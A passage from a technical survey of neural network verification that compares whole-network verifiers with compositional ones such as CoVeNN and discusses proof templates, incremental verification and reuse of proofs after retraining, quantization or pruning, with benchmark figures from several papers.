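The times for properties 2 and 3 are also hard to compare with the direct proofs, because Gopinath and colleagues give the longest time for any parallel job but not the total. A set of parallel jobs can finish sooner than a single proof while using much more computing time overall. For example, four jobs of 1 hour 30 minutes each would use six hours, more than the direct proof of property 3 took.

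### The same benchmark today

Reluplex is now mainly useful as a historical baseline. The competition's ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 problems, which apply the ten properties from the original Reluplex work to 45 networks. Verifying them originally took from seconds to days, and some proofs never finished.

Kaulen and colleagues report that three tools solved all 186 problems in 2025 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 of the properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. One of the three, nnenum, used only a CPU. At that limit, the whole benchmark would take at most six hours, about an hour longer than Reluplex needed for property 3 alone.

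Gopinath and colleagues also took their three properties from earlier work with Reluplex, though the competition may not include every combination of network and property. A whole-network tool from 2025 would probably prove all three faster than Prophecy did in 2019. To find out whether a pattern still saves time, one would have to run both the direct and the divided proof with a current verifier.

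### CoVeNN's results

The evaluation of CoVeNN used newer verifiers and much larger networks. Duong and colleagues generated 20 robustness properties for each of three autoencoders and four residual classifiers, all trained on small colour photographs. Each problem had a one-hour limit on a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. CoVeNN proved 95 of the 140 properties using NeuralSAT on the pieces, while NeuralSAT alone proved 14, according to *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*. CoVeNN proved 45 without refinement, when it stopped after computing its first boxes.

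| Network | Neurons | Pieces | NeuralSAT alone | CoVeNN without refinement | CoVeNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base autoencoder | 43,000 | 1–2 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| Wide autoencoder | 86,000 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Deep autoencoder | 44,000 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 6-block classifier | 283,000 | 1 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 12-block classifier | 627,000 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 18-block classifier | 700,000 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
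| 36-block classifier | 1,032,000 | 3 | 0 | 13 | 13 |

On the 36-block classifier, with its 110 layers, CoVeNN proved 65% of the properties, while the whole-network tools proved none.

Splitting also helped when CoVeNN used α,β-CROWN instead of NeuralSAT. α,β-CROWN proved 11 properties on whole networks and 59 on the pieces. Most of the difference between 59 and 95 comes from the base and wide autoencoders, where α,β-CROWN had trouble with one type of layer.

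CoVeNN proved 83 properties when it tightened 64 neurons per round, up to 95 with 128, and 91 or 92 with 256. Duong and colleagues compared these settings on the same 140 problems they used for the main results, so 95 may be slightly optimistic. Even at its worst setting, CoVeNN proved almost six times as many properties as NeuralSAT alone.

### Memory or fewer cases?

CoVeNN proved 81 more properties than NeuralSAT alone. Of these, 40 were for the three largest classifiers, where memory was clearly the obstacle. In a separate test with ten properties per network, both whole-network tools could analyze classifiers with up to nine blocks but ran out of memory on every property for those with 12, 18 or 36.

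Where NeuralSAT had enough memory in that test, CoVeNN proved the same number of properties, which was six on the three-block classifier, five on the six-block one and nine on the nine-block one. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* presents this as a sign that CoVeNN matches the underlying verifier. But CoVeNN did not split the six-block classifier in the main evaluation, and it may not have split any of these three small classifiers in this test. If so, the equal counts show only that NeuralSAT gives the same result when it runs inside CoVeNN.

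The proofs for the 36-block classifier also suggest that memory was the main problem. All 13 succeeded with CoVeNN's first boxes, and refining the boxes produced no more proofs. These properties therefore didn't need very precise hidden-layer sets once the analysis fitted on the GPU. A whole-network verifier that used less memory might prove some of them too.

Duong and colleagues retried the problems that had exhausted the GPU by running the whole-network tools on a CPU with 128 gigabytes of main memory, but in each case either the operating system stopped the tool or a single pass took more than 30 minutes. They didn't test a larger GPU or divide a whole-network analysis among several GPUs.

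The autoencoders have far fewer neurons than the classifiers, yet NeuralSAT alone proved only three of their 60 properties. CoVeNN proved 44, 41 of which needed refinement. On the wide and deep autoencoders, both whole-network tools ran out of memory or time on every problem. Duong and colleagues don't count the memory and time failures separately, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from needing less memory and how much from having fewer cases to check.

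Refinement worked best where CoVeNN could tighten the bounds on most neurons at the cut. On the base autoencoder, it tightened 90.6% of them and reduced their ranges by 31.2%, in about two rounds on average. On the deep autoencoder, it tightened only 7.6% and reduced their ranges by 5.3%, although it used more than three rounds. The initial boxes there may have been too loose for CoVeNN to tighten enough within an hour.

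The six-block classifier would have been a good test of the argument about case counts. It fits in memory, but NeuralSAT still failed to prove nine of its 20 properties. Cutting the network might have helped prove some of them by dividing the search. But CoVeNN never tried a cut, because its rules favour the largest pieces the verifier can handle.

### How far the results generalise

None of the 140 properties is known to be false, so the evaluation shows little about how CoVeNN would perform on a mix of true and false properties. CoVeNN can't refute a false property, so it may spend the full hour trying to prove one.

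In other tests, refutations make up a large share of the answers. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 problems in the main track of the 2025 competition, 1,082 of them by finding a counterexample. A tool that could only prove properties would have missed those 1,082, or 42% of the total. Searching the whole network for counterexamples before cutting it would recover many of them, since running a network on one input takes far less memory than proving something about a whole set of inputs.

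CoVeNN's networks are deep but have few parameters. The largest has about 706,000, compared with 138 million for the largest network in the 2025 competition, the image classifier VGG-16. The number of neurons is a better measure of how much memory an analysis needs, and by that measure CoVeNN's networks are larger than their parameter counts suggest. Convolutional networks can have more neurons than parameters because they use the same weights at many positions in an image, and the 36-block classifier has more than a million neurons. But the tests don't show that cutting works for networks with tens of millions of parameters.

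All the properties also concerned small changes to an image. A property covering a larger region of inputs would produce larger hidden-layer sets and probably a higher d.

### Progress in whole-network verification

Whole-network verifiers have kept improving. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved the most problems in the main track in 2025, followed by NeuralSAT with 2,437 and PyRAT with 2,092. α,β-CROWN won again in 2026.

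None of the seven tool descriptions from 2025 mentions cutting a network and proving the pieces separately. That includes NeuralSAT's, even though *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* describes CoVeNN as part of the NeuralSAT project. But the competition may give teams little incentive to cut networks. Teams could choose a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, as in the CoVeNN tests. They also proposed and voted on the benchmarks themselves, so they had little reason to choose networks that none of their tools could load.

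*CLIP-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of cases without cutting the network. It uses linear constraints that the verifier already has during branch and bound. These constraints remove parts of the input region that are irrelevant to the current case or already proved safe, and they tighten the ranges of hidden neurons. In the widened example, the case x + 1 < 0 lets the verifier shrink the input interval from [−2, 2] to [−2, −1]. The second neuron is then certainly on, so the verifier doesn't have to split it.

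In some tests, the clipping method reduced the number of cases by 96%, about a 25-fold reduction. That is close to the 31-fold reduction for a cut with ten unstable neurons on each side and a d of 5, but the two aren't directly comparable because the first was measured on favourable problems and the second is a worst-case calculation. Clipping needs no interface set, so it can't make a true property unprovable as a loose set can. α,β-CROWN used it in the 2025 competition, and its developers say it reduced both problem size and running time by more than half on a set of control problems.

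Another approach treats only a few ReLUs exactly. In *Solution-Aware Vs Global ReLU Selection*, Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) replace a few complex branch-and-bound searches with many small mixed-integer programs. Each program uses on/off variables only for the ReLUs that seem most important. With ten on/off variables, a program has at most 1,024 combinations, however many other neurons are unstable. The program has to relax the remaining unstable neurons, so the choice of ReLUs is crucial.

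These improvements make cutting less necessary for networks that fit in memory. They can also make cutting more effective, because CoVeNN can use any verifier that returns bounds. A faster verifier can prove tighter interface sets within the same time limit, and one that needs less memory can handle larger pieces, so the network needs fewer cuts.

### Deciding whether to cut

For a network that fits on the GPU, the evidence favours trying a whole-network verifier first. It preserves the dependence between layers and can return a counterexample. If the verifier runs out of memory even when handling one case at a time, cutting the network is a reasonable next step, especially if the network has a narrow layer or if coarse boxes are enough to prove the property.

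The choice is less clear when the network fits in memory but the search takes too long. In the 2025 competition, for example, α,β-CROWN solved 129 of 200 problems on two residual networks that classify photographs into 100 categories, with a limit of 100 seconds per problem. Judging by the case count, a cut could help with problems like the other 71, but CoVeNN's evaluation didn't include these networks.

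A tool can estimate the benefit of splitting before it starts a long search. It first bounds the whole network and counts the unstable neurons on each side of a possible cut. It then bounds the suffix again, using the interface set as its input, and counts how many more of the suffix's neurons are unstable. This increase is d, and computing it takes little more time than two bounding passes. If d is close to the number of unstable neurons in the prefix, the tool should tighten the interface set or move the cut before it tries to prove the suffix.

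## Can one hidden-layer specification serve many proofs?

Any suffix proof, like a proved activation pattern, can serve many input sets as long as the output property stays the same. This reuse matters because one question about an image often requires hundreds of queries. For example, if an attacker can repaint any 2 × 2 patch of a 28 × 28 digit, the patch has 27 × 27 = 729 possible positions, and the verifier treats each as a separate input set.

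### Proof templates

A proof template is a set T of hidden activations, usually a box, for which a verifier has already proved the suffix triple. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues introduced the idea in *Proof Transfer for Neural Network Verification* (2021), which they later published as *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*. For each new query, the verifier bounds the activations at the cut and checks whether the resulting set lies inside T. If it does, the sequential rule proves the property, and the verifier can skip the layers after the cut. Otherwise, it continues through the suffix as usual and loses only the time spent on the check.

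In the running example, suppose the first query covers x in [0, 0.2]. Then h1 lies in [1, 1.2] and h2 in [0.8, 1], so y is at least 1.8 and the property y ≥ 1 holds with a margin of 0.8. The verifier can therefore widen the box by 0.4 on every side, which brings the sum of the lower bounds down to 1. The resulting template, [0.6, 1.6] × [0.4, 1.4], covers every query whose x values all lie between −0.4 and 0.6. A query for x in [0.5, 0.9] doesn't fit, because h2 can be as low as 0.1, but the verifier can still prove it separately.

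For an image classifier, the usual construction has three steps:

1. Use binary search to find the largest ε for which the verifier can prove robustness when every pixel may change by up to ε.
2. Take the box that this analysis computes at the chosen layer.
3. Widen the box repeatedly, and keep the largest version for which the suffix proof still succeeds.

A tool can also build several templates for one image, each by changing only part of the image. In *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022) divided each digit into 7 × 7-pixel patches for one classifier, which gives 16 templates. With weights stored as 8-bit integers and random three-pixel changes, these templates covered 98% of the queries, compared with 73% for a single template. They analyzed the network with zonotopes but stored the templates as boxes, because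 checking containment in a box is fast.

### When a template saves time

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, give a formula for the speedup. If one unit of time is a full analysis of one query, it can be written as

S = 1 / (1 + b·m/r + c·m − ρ·(L − k)/L).

- L is the number of layers, and the templates are at layer k.
- r is the number of queries, and m is the number of templates.
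- b is the time to build one template, and c is the time to compare a query with one.
- ρ is the fraction of queries that fit inside at least one template.

The last term is the time saved by skipping the suffix. The two terms before it are the extra time for building and checking templates. The formula assumes that every layer takes the same time to analyze.

For example, take a seven-layer network with one template at layer 2, 1,000 queries and ρ = 0.8. Let b be 10, which is plausible because Ugare and colleagues typically needed 5 to 10 iterations to build a template, and let c be 0.01. The extra time is then 10/1,000 + 0.01 = 0.02, and the saving is 0.8 × 5/7 = 0.571. The speedup is 1/(1.02 − 0.571), or about 2.2. Changing the assumptions gives very different results:

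| Case | Speedup |
|---|---|
| As above | 2.23 |
| Template at layer 6, and every query fits | 1.14 |
| Only 10 queries | 0.70 |
| No query fits | 0.98 |

With the original settings, the template saves time overall if more than 2.8% of the queries fit it. A template at a late layer can't save much time even if every query fits, because little of the network remains to be verified after it. Templates also don't help with the standard robustness problem, where every pixel may change slightly, because each image then produces only one query. Ugare and colleagues found no overall speedup for that problem.

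### Why varied queries are a problem

A template has to be large enough to cover many queries but small enough for the suffix proof to succeed. Das and colleagues explain this conflict in terms of unstable neurons. When the cut comes just before a layer of ReLUs, the template gives an interval for each ReLU's input. The template covers a query only if each of these intervals contains the query's interval for the same neuron, so any neuron that is unstable in the query is also unstable in the template.

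A neuron that is unstable in any query a template covers is therefore unstable in the template too. If different queries make different neurons unstable, the template can have many unstable neurons even though each query has only a few. The verifier then has to relax all those ReLUs at once, and the suffix proof is likely to fail.

The widened running example shows this with two queries, if we cut just before the ReLUs and write v1 = x + 1 and v2 = 1 − x:

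- For x in [−2, −0.5], v1 lies in [−1, 0.5] and v2 in [1.5, 3], so only the first neuron is unstable.
- For x in [0.5, 2], the intervals are the other way round, and only the second neuron is unstable.

Interval arithmetic proves y ≥ 1.5 for each query. But the smallest box that covers both queries is [−1, 3] × [−1, 3], where both neurons are unstable. This box contains (−1, −1), where the output is 0, so it can't be a template for y ≥ 1. Two separate templates would work, but each extra template takes time to build and check.

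Das and colleagues measure how much the queries vary using what they call jointly stable neurons, the fraction of a layer's neurons that are stable in at least a fraction p of the queries. In the example, each neuron is stable in only one of the two queries, so the measure is 100% at p = 0.5 and 0% at p = 1. A steep drop like this means that a template can cover more queries only by including more unstable neurons.

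A neuron that is always on in one query and always off in another would also become unstable in a shared template, although the measure counts it as stable. Das and colleagues found no such neurons in their experiments.

### How often queries fit

Das and colleagues tested six networks on handwritten digits and six on small colour photographs, each with seven fully connected layers of 200 neurons. For each dataset, one network had standard training and one had PGD training, a form of adversarial training. The other four used methods that train for provable robustness: SABR, TAPS, CURE and CertifiedPatchDefense (CPD).

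They took 100 images per network and generated 1,000 queries from each by letting an attacker change between 1 and 30 randomly chosen pixels. They analyzed the queries with DeepZ, a zonotope verifier, and checked them against one template per layer. Tests with small patches and with combined changes in rotation, contrast and brightness gave similar results.

Few queries fitted the template at the first layer, where the number of jointly stable neurons usually fell quickly as p rose. More fitted at later layers, where the queries had more similar activations. Coverage also depended heavily on the training method. Templates generally covered fewer queries on networks with standard or PGD training, in the early layers for digits and in every layer for photographs. Coverage also differed among methods designed for provable robustness, and at layer 2 on digits it was about 80% of queries for TAPS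 but less than 60% for CPD.

Joint stability doesn't always predict reuse. In the photograph networks with standard and PGD training, many early-layer neurons were jointly stable, but few queries fitted a template. Joint stability depends only on whether a neuron's intervals cross zero, not on where they lie. A neuron that ranges over [1, 2] in one query and [8, 9] in another is stable in both, but a template built around the first query may not cover the second.

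The CURE digit network was an exception in the other direction, because templates covered about 60% to 80% of queries from layer 2 onwards even though joint stability fell at the strictest thresholds. A template can save time without covering every query, so low joint stability at p = 1 doesn't rule out a useful template.

### Choosing the layers automatically

Earlier researchers usually chose the template layers by hand. Das and colleagues' tool, FastCert, chooses them separately for each image. It builds one, two or four templates at each candidate layer and checks them against 200 sample queries. It then uses the speedup formula to calculate how many queries must fit for the templates to save time. If no layer reaches that threshold, FastCert verifies the image without templates.

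A larger test used queries generated with Calzone and CoverD, two tools for proving that changing any three pixels can't alter the label. These tools often check larger groups first, because robustness to any change in a group of 100 pixels implies robustness to changing any three of them. Each network had 750,000 queries from 10 images. The comparison policy always used one template at layer 2 and another at layer 3.

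Some of the results for DeepZ with Calzone's queries were as follows, where "fit" is the reported rate at which queries fitted a template and the speedups are relative to using no templates:

| Network | Fixed layers: fit | Fixed layers: speedup | FastCert: fit | FastCert: speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, large CPD | 87.0% | 1.91 | 98.6% | 2.10 |
| Digits, standard | 56.0% | 1.21 | 90.2% | 1.34 |
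| Digits, PGD | 0.5% | 0.91 | 88.7% | 1.17 |
| Photographs, large CPD | 46.3% | 1.31 | 68.4% | 1.45 |
| Photographs, standard | 0.0% | 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.99 |

Across all the tests, the fixed policy's speedup ranged from 0.86 to 1.91 times, so in the worst case verification took about 16% longer. Building the templates took very little time compared with verifying 75,000 queries per image, so almost all of the extra time must have come from checking queries against templates that didn't cover them.

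FastCert was on average 1.13 times as fast as the fixed policy. It was faster in 46 of 48 combinations of network, query generator and analysis method, tied in one and was slightly slower in one. Much of its value comes from avoiding templates where they don't help, which reduced the average slowdown in those cases from 10.1% to 1.6%.

The reported fit rates can't all be fractions of the full set of queries. On the CURE digit network, interval analysis proved only 31.5% of Calzone's queries, but the reported fit rate for FastCert was 82.9%. Any query that fits inside a template is proved, so the rate presumably counts only provable queries. In that case, templates covered about 26% of all queries, which is more consistent with the speedup of 1.10.

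The networks in this test had at most 8,448 neurons, and the verifiers used a single pass without branch and bound. The results therefore don't show how much templates would help the leading complete verifiers. Das and colleagues also left out the SABR and TAPS networks, because the verifiers could prove far fewer of the new queries on them.

### What to prove again after a change

Developers often retrain a network or extend the inputs it has to handle. With a cut, they may have to repeat only part of the proof. If I is the old interface set, the sequential rule determines which part:

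| Change | Proof to repeat | Proof that remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| New weights in the prefix only | prefix triple | suffix triple |
| New weights in the suffix only | suffix triple | prefix triple |
| Wider input set | prefix triple | suffix triple |
| Stricter output property | suffix triple | prefix triple |
| New weights in both pieces | both | neither |

Even in the last case, the old set may still work, so the tool can check both pieces against it in parallel.

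Whether the old set still works after retraining depends on how much slack it has. The interface set in the running example is h1 + h2 ≥ 1 with both activations non-negative. If retraining changes the first neuron to ReLU(0.9x + 1), the sum is still at least 1.9 for x in [−1, 1], so the new prefix triple holds. If retraining instead changes the suffix to y = 0.9h1 + 1.1h2, the old set fails because it contains (1, 0), where y is 0.9, even though the network's real outputs are all at least 1.8. The tighter set h1 + h2 ≥ 1.5 would work for both changes, because it guarantees an output of at least 1.35 from the new suffix.

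A loose interface set is thus better if the prefix changes later, but a tight one is better if the suffix changes, so making templates as large as possible has a drawback. Ugare and colleagues found that starting from an ε slightly below the maximum often gave templates that were easier to reuse on other networks.

*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) applies this idea to proofs with a set at every layer. When the input set grows, the method checks whether the activations after the second layer still lie in the old set there. If they do, the rest of the proof remains valid. One example widens the inputs from [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] to [−1, 1.1] × [−1, 1.1]. Interval arithmetic raises the upper bound on a second-layer neuron from 12 to 12.4, which is outside the old set. But an exact solver, which only has to analyze the first two layers, shows that the neuron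 never exceeds 6.2, so the old set still works.

If the check fails at layer 2, the tool can compute new sets for the following layers until the output of one piece fits inside an old set. It can repair a proof after retraining in the same way. If one layer's set no longer works, the tool replaces it and continues forward until the new activations fit inside an old set. In the worst case, it has to verify the whole network from the beginning.

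Cheng and Yan also describe a check that needs no hidden-layer sets. Suppose a network's output can change by at most 100 times the change in its input, and every new input is within 0.02 of an old one. If the old outputs lay in [1, 8], the new ones must lie in [−1, 10], so a property that allows any output in [−10, 10] still holds.

Cheng and Yan tested proof reuse on a one-tenth-scale model car that steers using camera images. As with the Audi network, the proof covered only the later layers, and the box bounding their inputs came from recorded activations. When new images produced activations outside the box, Cheng and Yan enlarged it and checked the property again. This took between 0.16% and 5.27% of the original verification time in four cases. After retraining, the check took between 4.19% and 8.52% of the original time in three cases and 37.52% in the fourth, where the original proof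 had been fast.

The figures for retraining count only the longest of the parallel checks, so the total computing time was higher. The properties held after every change, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well the repair method works when an old set fails.

### Quantized and pruned networks

Developers often compress a finished network by quantization, which stores weights less precisely, or pruning, which removes some of them. Changes in the suffix mean that the old templates are no longer proved safe. Ugare and colleagues' tool, FANC, adapts the templates to each new network:

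1. It runs the original image through the new prefix to find its activations at the cut.
2. It widens each template to include a small box around those activations.
3. It tries to prove the suffix triple for each widened template on the new network, and discards any template that fails.
4. It checks each query against the templates that remain.

The second step uses one ordinary run of the network, so it takes very little time. This step isn't guaranteed to help, but the third step makes the method sound. In the tests, the average speedup was 1.5x with widening and 1.26x without it.

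For quantized networks, the median speedup over DeepZ was 1.55 times and the maximum was 4.1 times, excluding the time to build the original templates. When Ugare and colleagues included that time and verified the original network and one compressed version, the speedup ranged from 0.99 to 2.35 times. All the networks were trained with methods designed to make robustness provable, because DeepZ usually failed on other networks even before compression.

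In the pruning tests, templates made verification of one fully connected digit classifier 2.8 times as fast before any pruning. When the same templates were reused on pruned versions of the network, the speedup stayed at about 2.7 to 2.8 until 60% of the weights had been pruned, then fell to 1.09 at 70% and 0.97 at 80%. Up to 60% pruning, reuse therefore preserved the existing speedup and avoided rebuilding the templates, which took about 11 seconds. At 10% pruning, DeepZ took 31.1 seconds and FANC took 11.4. If building new templates for that network also took 11 seconds, the speedup would have been only about 1.4.

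### Reusing conflicts and case splits

Some verifiers reuse parts of an earlier search without storing a hidden-layer set. IVAN, the tool in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), keeps the tree of cases from a branch-and-bound proof and uses it to guide the proof for an updated network. It can start with the case splits that worked before, but it must still prove the resulting cases with the new weights.

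In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) instead reuse facts, called conflicts, about a network that hasn't changed. A conflict is a combination of on/off neuron states for which the verifier has shown that no counterexample exists. If a later query covers only a subset of the original inputs and a subset of the original bad outputs, the conflict remains valid, and the verifier can skip that combination.

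For instance, "h1 off" is a conflict for x in [−0.5, 2], because x + 1 is always positive there. It remains a conflict for [0, 1] but not for [−2, 2]. A template, by contrast, can cover a wider or entirely different set of inputs, provided that their activations fit inside it. But a conflict can involve neurons from several layers and needs no cut.

Elsaleh and colleagues added the method to Marabou and tested it on three tasks. The first was finding the largest perturbation to which a digit classifier was robust. The method reduced the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds and raised the number of solved images from 160 to 185 out of 1,000. In this task, each query could use conflicts only from queries with larger perturbations. The second task was proving properties of a spacecraft controller, using proofs that required splitting the input, and the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9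 seconds. The third was finding a small set of pixels that guarantees a classification, and the average set shrank only from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels.

Conflicts in the suffix would also stay valid as a tool tightens an interface set, but Elsaleh and colleagues didn't test this on a network with a cut.
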